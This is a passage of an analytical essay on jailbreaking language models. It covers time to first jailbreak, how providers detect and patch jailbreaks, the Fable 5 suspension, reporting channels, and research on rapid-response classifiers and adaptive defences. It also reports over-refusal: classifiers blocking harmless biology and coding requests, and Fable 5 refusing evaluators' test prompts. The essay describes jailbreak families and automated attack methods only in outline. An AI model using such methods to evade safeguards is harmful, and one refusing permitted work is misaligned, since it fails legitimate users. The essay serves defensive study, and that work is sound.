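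The switch to Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked requests could explain why some of the answers came from another model, but only Anthropic has the logs to confirm it. Someone who has the screenshots and knows the subject could more easily test the point about public information.

Whether Anthropic is right about the word "jailbreak" depends on the definition. Anthropic's general definition covers bypassing any safeguard, and the company counts trained refusal among Fable 5's defences. By that definition, talking the model out of a refusal is a jailbreak even if the classifiers keep working. For some topics, refusal may also be the main barrier. Anthropic doesn't list psychological manipulation, for instance, among the subjects its new classifiers cover.

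Three weeks later, Anthropic used finer categories for jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the user an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and ranks between a minor jailbreak and a universal one. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. If that includes Pliny's, the company had gone from saying it wasn't a real jailbreak to calling it a minor one, which seems the better description.

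The time to first jailbreak for Fable 5 therefore depends on where the line is:

| What counts as a break | First break of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Any jailbreak, by the finder's own standard | Within hours of release, according to 0DIN |
| An answer the classifiers should have blocked, even if probably harmless | By 12 June, three days after release, when the US government acted on the Amazon researchers' report |
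| A specific harmful behaviour | None that Anthropic accepted by 30 June |
| A whole class of harmful behaviours | None known to Anthropic by 30 June |

The last two rows matter most for judging whether a model could help with a weapon or a large cyberattack, and Anthropic has the stronger argument on those. But Pliny's claim and the eleven from 0DIN are reasonable evidence that people quickly got past some of the model's refusals, and it is fair to count those failures against a provider that advertises refusals as a safeguard.

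The dates in the table also make Fable 5 look harder to break than the evidence justifies. There are 21 days between 9 and 30 June, but Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, so the public had only about three days to try to break it. Although some expert testers continued to work on it, the absence of a public universal jailbreak by the end of the month is very weak evidence of how the model would hold up over a normal release.

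### Expert hours, calendar days and money

Forty expert hours take one person a working week. If 40 people of the same skill search in parallel, the first of them may succeed in an hour. More generally, if a jailbreak takes H hours of useful searching and n people each search for h hours a day, the expected number of days is

H / (n × h).

The formula assumes that people don't repeat each other's attempts and that the work divides evenly. If half of all attempts are duplicates, 40 people need two hours. If an attack depends on discoveries that each build on the one before, extra people help even less.

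Because of n, hours and days can move in opposite directions. Suppose that between two models the work needed rises from 40 hours to 400. Over the same period, jailbreaking becomes a more common skill, so the number of experts who try on launch day grows from 10 to 200, and the price of an expert's hour falls from $100 to $50. These numbers are invented:

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Change |
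|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 40 | 400 | 10 times as many |
| Cost at the going rate | $4,000 | $20,000 | 5 times as much |
| Time until someone succeeds | 4 hours | 2 hours | Half as long |

A provider could truthfully report that its model had become ten times harder to break even if users had broken it in half the time.

The first "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared about two weeks after ChatGPT did. By 2025 and 2026, people were claiming to have jailbroken new models within a day of release. Two weeks overstates the time to ChatGPT's first jailbreak, because users were already sharing other prompts. On the loosest definition of a jailbreak, there is no sign that the calendar time to break a new model has increased, but far more people are now searching for jailbreaks, and they start with years of published techniques.

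The crowd is also large enough to match the hours spent on large red-teaming efforts. Reddit's jailbreaking forum had over 229,000 members when it closed. If 2% of them had spent an hour each on a new model, they would have come close to the 5,000 hours that went into GPT-5's red-teaming, though most of them would have contributed little. A few dozen skilled people working through a launch weekend are a more serious threat. Forty of them working 8 hours a day would put in 960 hours in three days, close to the 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty.

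The cost of breaking a model can change differently from the expert hours it takes, because software can replace part of the expert's work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Building such a tool takes scarce skill, but using it on the next model may take mostly computing time. Expert hours per model could then fall sharply even if no safeguard got weaker, and the price of computing would become the better measure of how hard a model is to break.

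Expert hours remain the best of these measures for comparing safeguards, provided that the testers' skill and access and the standard for success stay the same. By that measure, the strongest defences against biological misuse have probably improved a good deal since 2024. For cyber misuse, AISI succeeded quickly against GPT-5.6, while the bounty on Fable 5 was fruitless, but the testers had such different access that neither result refutes the other. The public's exposure depends on calendar time, which red-team figures help estimate only if we also know how many capable people will be trying to break the model.

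## How long providers take to notice and fix a jailbreak

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the company's protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It says that training a classifier to block a new jailbreak can take 30 to 40 minutes once Anthropic has examples, and that the company can often complete the whole fix, including training, in one to ten days. Training is therefore a small part of the time to fix (F), even when everything goes well.

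The provider first has to notice the jailbreak. It then judges how serious the jailbreak is, builds a fix, checks how many harmless requests the fix blocks, and releases it:

F = noticing + judging + building + checking + releasing.

Suppose that these stages take 14 days, 1 day, 40 minutes, 2 hours and 2 days, for a total of about 17 days. The building and checking times are the upper ends of Anthropic's figures, and the others are invented. The company would save 36 minutes by training its classifier ten times faster, and a week by noticing jailbreaks twice as fast. The published figures mostly cover building and checking.

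### Noticing

Anthropic learns of jailbreaks in several ways. It runs classifiers over past conversations, and these can be more powerful than the ones that screen live traffic because no user is waiting for them to finish. It pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. It also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Anthropic calculates that a skilled red-teamer who needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour if paid the maximum.

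The bounty also lets Anthropic test its monitoring. Because it knows that bounty hunters are trying to get past the safeguards, it can check what share of their successful attempts the monitoring classifiers catch. That share would be the most useful number for judging this stage, but the public version of the report doesn't include it.

How soon monitoring catches a jailbreak depends on how often people use it. If monitors flag each jailbroken conversation with probability q, independently of the others, people will on average use the jailbreak 1/q times up to and including the first flag. If q is 1%, that is 100 uses, which would take about two and a half hours on a forum whose members use the jailbreak 1,000 times a day, and about ten days for one person who uses it 10 times a day. These numbers are invented, but in general providers should notice popular jailbreaks sooner than secret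 ones. If a jailbreak also evades the monitors, q is close to zero and the provider learns of it only when somebody reports it.

Anthropic considers secret universal jailbreaks a smaller danger than public ones. Someone working alone would have to find one long before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online do. A buyer would need a seller whose other customers all keep quiet and forgo the bounty. This is reasonable if searchers tend to find the same jailbreaks. But if many different ones exist, a secret jailbreak could last much longer. The Discord users who asked each other to keep prompts off public platforms evidently thought secrecy helped.

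Stored conversations let a provider look for earlier uses of a jailbreak it has just learned about. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for this kind of research, and said the change had real downsides with customers. But if the company deletes the data after 30 days, a jailbreak used quietly for three months will look at most one month old. Since F starts at the first use, even the provider may underestimate it.

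### Building a fix from one example

The method behind the 40-minute figure comes from *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They noted that even the best published defences had been broken within hours of release, and proposed that providers instead get good at blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Lead author Alwin Peng worked at Anthropic, as did Mrinank Sharma, whose remarks on deterrence appeared earlier.

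RapidResponseBench, a benchmark built to test the idea, uses six published attack methods from broad families such as disguised text, fictional framing and conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a version of Meta's LlamaGuard checking the prompts.

The defender starts with one successful example of each attack. A language model summarises how the example works, then writes about 1,000 similar prompts that ask for other harmful things, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They then retrain the classifier on these prompts and on harmless prompts from the real conversations in WildChat, and set its threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before. Finally, they attack the system again, first using the same methods with new requests, then using variants of those methods that the classifier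 has never seen.

The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Much of the drop came from proliferation, which added generated prompts to the training examples. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with 1.3% when they added the generated prompts.

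They also tried four other defences. One of these, a filter that looks for patterns in the text, cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse than the retrained classifier on the variants. This is good evidence for the earlier point that users can get past a simple block by rewording their prompts.

"Rapid" in the benchmark's name refers to how few examples the defence needs. The researchers did not time how long a provider would take to carry out the steps. They also chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it. The benchmark may also understate the defence's small effect on harmless requests, because the researchers used WildChat prompts both to train the classifier and to measure refusals.

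Peng and colleagues' most important assumption is that the provider can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it to the user, although not while the model is writing it. This is plausible for some answers, since a later review can use a slower model or a person. The benchmark treats a larger model's judgments about which answers are harmful as correct. A real monitor will miss some jailbreaks, and a missed jailbreak gives the provider no example to learn from. The 240-fold result therefore measures how well a provider can respond to a jailbreak it has already detected.

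Peng and colleagues say rapid response would reduce real misuse most if each failure does little harm, because the provider then has time to act. They say its success also depends heavily on whether people use a jailbreak for something trivial, such as getting a model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. If they do, the many people who jailbreak chatbots for fun give the provider early warning. But someone planning a serious attack could also copy a method that these hobbyists have already tested.

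### Checking and releasing the fix

Anthropic later tried proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people who had red-teamed its early classifiers. It generated variations on the older half of the prompts, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the newer half. The jailbreak success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a more realistic test than RapidResponseBench because people wrote the attacks and the classifier was tested on later ones. It is still easier than the real task because the testers weren't attacking the retrained classifier, and anyone who found a promising approach in the first half probably kept using it in the second.

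Anthropic needed one to two hours to evaluate a new classifier. On a set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless material that it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expects that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably lower that share. After a result like this, a provider has to choose between releasing a fix that blocks more harmless biology questions and spending more time improving it.

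That extra time can be long. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic then spent several weeks refining the classifier, and the update it announced on 7 August cut the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic thought that waiting for a more accurate classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Blocking a jailbreak too broadly at first, as suggested earlier, would also keep F short, but honest users may face false refusals for two months.

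Releasing the classifier can add further delay, sometimes days, according to Anthropic. This may explain much of why a fix takes one to ten days even though building and evaluating a classifier takes a few hours.

The faster schedule also applies only to jailbreaks that Anthropic can block by adjusting its classifiers. If an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, the company may have to develop a new kind of defence, which it expects to take weeks to months. Its response time depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well the jailbreak works, what a fix would require and how much the fix would affect legitimate users.

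Anthropic combined these considerations into a forecast, which is unusual for a provider. It expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less. In the simple model, where N is the time to next jailbreak, this means that

F / (F + N) is at most 1/5 to 1/10,

so N has to be at least 4 to 9 times F. If a fix takes 1 day, users have to need 4 to 9 days to find a replacement. If it takes 10 days, they have to need 40 to 90. The forecast would put Anthropic well ahead of users, but it dates from May 2025 and comes from the company whose safeguards were under assessment. It also leaves out any jailbreak that an ordinary internet search wouldn't turn up.

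### What is known about OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says it fixed one problem in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had found ordinary software flaws in the product and combined them with an attack that hijacks an AI agent. The combination worked about half the time.

CAISI was attacking the user's agent, not trying to get forbidden help from a model, so the case is not a jailbreak as defined here. Repairing a software flaw also doesn't usually require a new classifier or a check for false refusals. CAISI reported the attack directly, so OpenAI didn't have to detect it. The example shows that OpenAI can release an urgent change in a day, but it is little evidence of how long the earlier stages of a fix take.

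OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, but it directs reports about AI safety to separate channels. The private testing of GPT-5.6 described in the previous section gives a rough upper limit on how long jailbreak fixes take. Testing began about a month before launch, so if OpenAI fixed everything the testers found before launch, no fix took longer than about a month. However, OpenAI had a launch approaching, and it may be slower to fix a jailbreak that appears months later.

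Google seems to think jailbreaks take a long time to fix. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write in AI Frontiers that Google has said a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, and point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

The disagreement may depend on what the provider has already built. Retraining a classifier is quick, but only if the provider already has one. FAR.AI found strong early blocking in biology but not elsewhere, so Google could probably respond quickly to a biology jailbreak. For cyber, it might first have to build a classifier and check how often it disrupts legitimate programming work. This account comes from Google's critics, and Google may be doing more than they can see from outside.

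### The suspension and return of Fable 5

The best-documented case is the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. The times below are US Eastern and come from Anthropic's announcements and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past the safeguards |
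| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios, and officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

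The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws. On 30 June, after more thorough testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask.

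A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, also says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

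Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was, although it ran the comparison with the other models itself. But the government identified a real weakness in the process. A provider that judges a jailbreak to be minor has little reason to hurry, and if it is wrong, the jailbreak stays open even if the company can train a classifier quickly. By Anthropic's 2025 figures, building and evaluating a classifier takes between one and a half and nearly three hours, before any delay in releasing it, so the company could have met a 90-minute deadline that afternoon only by withdrawing the model.

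The model returned nineteen days after its suspension, but that period covered more than the fix. Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and negotiated an end to the controls, while CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready. Building and testing it took at most the 18 days to 30 June, and may have taken far less.

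F could even be three days or less by the strict definition, because nobody could use the jailbreak once Fable 5 was offline. But nobody could use the model for anything else either, so this is the extreme case of a provider stopping jailbreaks by refusing every request.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and the model was already very cautious. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the suspension, several independent organisations couldn't evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it did so every time.

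If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, the company made the model worse for honest programmers in order to block something that did almost no harm. That may still have been sensible, since the alternative was probably a longer suspension. But we can't infer from a fix made under that pressure how Anthropic would weigh false refusals on its own.

Anthropic has since set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has also drafted a severity scale and promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. These changes should shorten its response to an emergency. Amazon's finding would not have qualified for the preliminary measures, because Anthropic considers it minor.

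### Where people can report a jailbreak

Unlike Amazon, which could call senior officials, most people who find a jailbreak have no one to contact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that this delays fixes. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Both know the process well and have a professional interest in providers taking outside findings seriously.

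They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Users of Google's chatbot can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't explain how they got it and receive no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If nobody read the email, xAI may not have reached the first stage of a fix.

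A second complaint concerns the secrecy of both companies' bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a jailbreak published before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem.

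The agreements can also delay fixes at other providers. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the others. One company might then fix a jailbreak in a week while its competitors remain exposed for months. The secrecy also helps explain why so few figures for F are public, since the people who know when they reported a jailbreak and when it stopped working often can't disclose those dates.

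Barton-Cooper and Gleave's third complaint is that providers grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see. Anthropic confirms that it awards bounties at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. A company that advertises strong safeguards has an obvious reason to grade a jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that providers may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a danger could later help people sue them for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this has happened. The Fable 5 case suggests that outsiders can make the opposite mistake and treat a minor jailbreak as an emergency.

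Anthropic's open but unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 meets several of these objections. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the programme but attribute it to pressure after the suspension, and note that Anthropic has no similar programme for biological or chemical weapons.

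Some reports reach providers in other ways. UK AISI researchers work directly with providers to find and fix weaknesses, and NIST credits its own centre, CAISI, with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool. It sends reports to a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988, but it can't make an AI company respond.

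CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before deciding how to respond. In June, officials could have used this process to find out fairly quickly whether older models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. The process would also put another organisation between the finder and the provider, so it would speed up fixes only if officials passed each report on before finishing their own assessment.

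## Whether a fix lasts

Blocking a jailbreak within a day gains a provider little if users find another the next morning. The time to next jailbreak (N) is how long users take to find another one after a fix. In the tests of GPT-5.6, AISI's testers often needed only hours to find another universal jailbreak after OpenAI changed its safeguards. Few outsiders have those testers' skill and access, so a few hours is probably close to the shortest N for a universal jailbreak. If jailbreaks are becoming scarcer, N should grow from one fix to the next.

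### Blocking one prompt or a whole family

Jailbreaks come in families of prompts that work for the same reason. A fix for one prompt doesn't stop the rest of its family. Users could produce new "Do Anything Now" versions within days or weeks, probably because each was a revision of the last. They have to find a different weakness only when a fix blocks the whole family. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier cut the success of unseen variants more than 15-fold, which suggests that one fix can block much of a family, at least when nobody is trying to get around it.

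Suppose that a provider fixes every jailbreak in one day, and that users need one day to find a variant of a blocked prompt but 30 days to find a new family. If every fix is narrow, the model is open to a jailbreak half the time. If half of the fixes block the whole family, users need an average of 15.5 days to find the next jailbreak, and the model is open about 6% of the time. If every fix blocks the whole family, the share falls to about 3%. With these invented numbers, a provider gets most of the benefit even if half of its fixes are narrow. This matters because blocking some whole families, such as role-play, would also stop a lot of harmless use.

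### Many families at once

The simple model follows one jailbreak at a time. If there are n families, each open for a share p of the time and independent of the others, then at least one is open for a share

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a fix in 1 day and a replacement in 30, p is 1/31, which gives:

| Families (n) | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 50 | 81% |
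| 100 | 96% |

With 20 families, the model is open about half the time, even if the provider fixes every jailbreak in a day and each family then stays closed for a month. Each family would have to stay closed for about 390 days to reduce the model's open time to 5%. A provider that measures only how long individual fixes last could therefore think it is far ahead when it isn't.

Real families are unlikely to be independent. If the same flaw in training causes several of them, one retraining may close them together, and their open periods will overlap. With complete overlap, the model is open 3% of the time however many families there are. Dependence can also leave the model open for longer, because users who lose one family may turn to another, so that the open periods follow one another. If the periods never overlapped, 20 families would leave the model open for 20/31 of the time, or about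 65%. With the same p and n, the share can therefore be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

The formula also assumes that users search each of the 20 families as productively as they would search a single one. If all users together find only one jailbreak a month, however many families they search, the share stays near 3%. More families hurt the provider only if they make the next jailbreak easier to find or attract more people to the search.

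Whether the supply runs down depends on how quickly providers close families for good and how quickly new ones appear. If a provider permanently closes a quarter of the remaining families each year and nothing replaces them, 20 families fall to about 5 in five years. If four new ones also appear each year, the number settles at 16, where the provider closes four a year and four replace them. New families seem likely to keep appearing if, as Wei and colleagues argued, each new ability gives safety training more to cover.

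### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks can never run out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the share of the bad source before anyone types a prompt, and safety training makes it small. The proof assumes that α is above zero, that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that each further sentence distinguishes the two sources by at least a fixed average amount, β. A suitable prompt then shifts the mixture towards the bad source with every sentence. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

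(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can make the whole model behave as badly as they assume the bad source does, to within a margin ε.

Safety training helps only slowly here, because α appears inside a logarithm. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20. Making the bad source a million times rarer adds about 13.8 to the sum in brackets, so the attacker needs only about one to three more sentences. Under the theorem, training still helps providers somewhat, because attackers need a longer prompt against a better-trained model and providers can limit how much users type. A standing instruction to behave well also lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

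The assumption about α is doubtful for some kinds of harm. A model that never learned how to make a particular weapon may have no accurate instructions for a prompt to bring out. The experiments tested attitudes such as agreeableness, not dangerous knowledge. The theorem also describes a model without a separate classifier that can block the exchange.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that read prompts, can't see inside the language model and run much faster than it. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model with a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can unlock without a set amount of computing. The model has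 time to unlock a harmful request, but the filter doesn't.

They prove a similar result for filters that read answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This result applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. It doesn't rule out filtering answers that are easy to recognise as harmful, as plain instructions for a weapon presumably often are.

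Both theorems show that filtering fails for at least one model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. People had considered a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Providers can also avoid some of the theorems' assumptions. Anthropic's newer classifiers include a probe that reads the main model's internal activations, and a provider that reviews stored conversations can use a model as slow as the one that answered. The probe is consistent with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards need access to the model's internals.

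The larger problem with using these proofs to judge speed is that neither measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak, which may exist and still take thirty years to find. Wolf and colleagues partly address this because their proof shows how to construct the prompt, and prompts built this way did make Llama 2 13B misbehave. But they used a downloaded model that they could also retrain, and most users of a hosted model don't have that access.

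The proofs also leave out account monitoring. They cover how a model or filter handles a given prompt or conversation, but not the failed attempts an attacker may have to make on the provider's service before finding a prompt that works.

### Defences that learn from attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers can get past most published defences by adapting to them. Most of those defences stay the same while the attacker experiments. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), Le, Gondi and colleagues built one that changes too.

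After each task, the system uses a separate call to the same language model to judge, from the full record, whether the model did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a short rule that states when it applies, what to check for and how to respond. It then merges the rule with an existing one or files it in a tree, where general rules cover more specific ones. When the next request arrives, the system adds up to three relevant rules, along with the general rules above them, to the model's instructions. The defence can therefore learn from a jailbreak without changing the model's parameters.

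The researchers tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against two automated attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the model's answers. Each attack had a fixed number of attempts per request. The table compares the attack success rates with those for the best of four other defences:

| Model and attack | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
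| DeepSeek V4 Flash, attack A | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, attack B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, attack A | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, attack B | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, attack A | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, attack B | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The gains on DeepSeek V4 Flash are very large, but in three of the other four rows, an existing defence did nearly as well. Learning therefore adds less than the headline figures suggest for a model that already resists most attacks.

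In one run of 100 requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash, attack A succeeded on 98 without a defence and on 10 with this one. Some of those 10 successes came early, before the system had any rules, and a few more came late in the run. The median number of rounds a successful attack needed rose from 3 to 11.5. The extra rounds would be a nuisance for a person, but software can run them easily.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether jailbreaks run out. The researchers stopped the defence from learning after the first 100 requests and let attack B continue against GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded 13.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% without a defence and 9.4% when the defence kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early rules, which suggests that the attack kept reusing earlier ideas. But a person might invent something new, and Le and colleagues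 acknowledge that their defence may do worse against attacks unlike the earlier ones.

Learning modestly reduced the score on one set of harmless tasks, from 67.3% to 63.1%. In a separate test on those tasks, a fixed set of 14 rules raised the share of needless refusals from 0% to 5.1%. This happens partly because the judge sometimes mistakes a legitimate task for a harmful one and writes a rule against it. A defence that runs for years could accumulate such rules. Attackers may also try to corrupt its memory, as other researchers have shown with similar systems. Like Peng and colleagues' method, the defence learns only from jailbreaks it detects.

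### Automated search on both sides

Providers and attackers can both now use software to look for jailbreaks. In a simplified case, this favours the provider more the fewer jailbreaks it misses. Suppose that a model has a fixed pool of jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and that the provider searches at random before release and blocks everything it finds. If it misses a share r of them, an attacker's search takes 1/r times as long as it would have without the provider's search.

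Now suppose that better software makes both sides twice as fast. The provider misses only r² of the pool, and the attacker, who is also twice as fast, needs

1 / (2r²)

times the original search time. This is longer than before only if r is below one half. If the provider was already finding 90% of the jailbreaks, the attacker's search goes from 10 times the original time to 50 times. If it was finding only 10%, the attacker's search gets almost twice as fast. Better software therefore helps whichever side is already doing well, and a provider needs to be able to find most of the pool.

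Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes that software developers are reaching that point with ordinary security holes. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 a few weeks earlier. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single hole. If machines make every hole easy to find, developers can find them all first, because "the defects are finite."

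The same software can serve attackers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, according to AISI, Mythos can carry out multi-stage attacks on computer networks by itself. Defenders also have to fix the holes once they are found. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks during the earlier project, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), and Mozilla warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside to keep up.

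AI providers share some of Mozilla's advantages. They can search before release, use the model's internals and run as many attempts as they can afford without risking a ban. But Mozilla is optimistic because people design a browser in separate parts that a person can understand. Nobody designs a language model's parameters that way, so we have much less reason to think a search could find most of its jailbreaks. Repairing a hole in a browser also doesn't usually stop it from opening harmless pages, whereas blocking a jailbreak can make a model refuse harmless requests, so a provider may hesitate to block one it has found.

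### Whether software runs out of security holes

Long before AI could look for security holes, researchers argued about whether the supply runs out. For *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined a US government index of vulnerabilities. If fixing holes used up the supply, people should find fewer in a given program as it ages. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped holes by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline. He concluded only that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery.

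Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used better data on one system. They chose OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and used its code history to work out when each vulnerability had appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already present at the start. Reports of those 87 fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that the expected rate of these reports fell from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 68% of the vulnerabilities present at the start.

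So the supply of vulnerabilities did seem to shrink, but slowly. Half of the old ones that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't adjust for search effort, so some of the decline may have come from fewer people looking. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age, though newer code wasn't necessarily safer.

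Shi and colleagues counted 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities between 2011 and 2020, or about 180 a year. By April 2026, Mythos had found 271 in one evaluation, which is about a year and a half's worth if the two counts are comparable. A fall in reports may therefore mean that people have found most of what their current methods can find. Similarly, a new search method could find many more jailbreaks even after reports to a provider's bounty programme have fallen.

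The comparison with software probably makes AI providers look better than they are. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the security hole, while retraining a classifier only makes a family of jailbreaks less likely to work. An even bigger difference is that OpenBSD's developers had years to clean the same code, at least 61% of which stayed unchanged throughout Ozment and Schechter's study. People found only 5 of the 87 old holes in the first six months, and a provider may replace a language model in about that time. The provider can reuse the old model's classifiers and training data, but the new model may also have new weaknesses.

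On the other hand, a provider can search for jailbreaks much faster than people could search OpenBSD's code by hand twenty years ago. But Rescorla assumed that researchers look in different places and so mostly find different holes. If that is true of jailbreaks, blocking everything that bounty hunters report may leave most of the secret ones unblocked.

### The decline of iPhone jailbreaks

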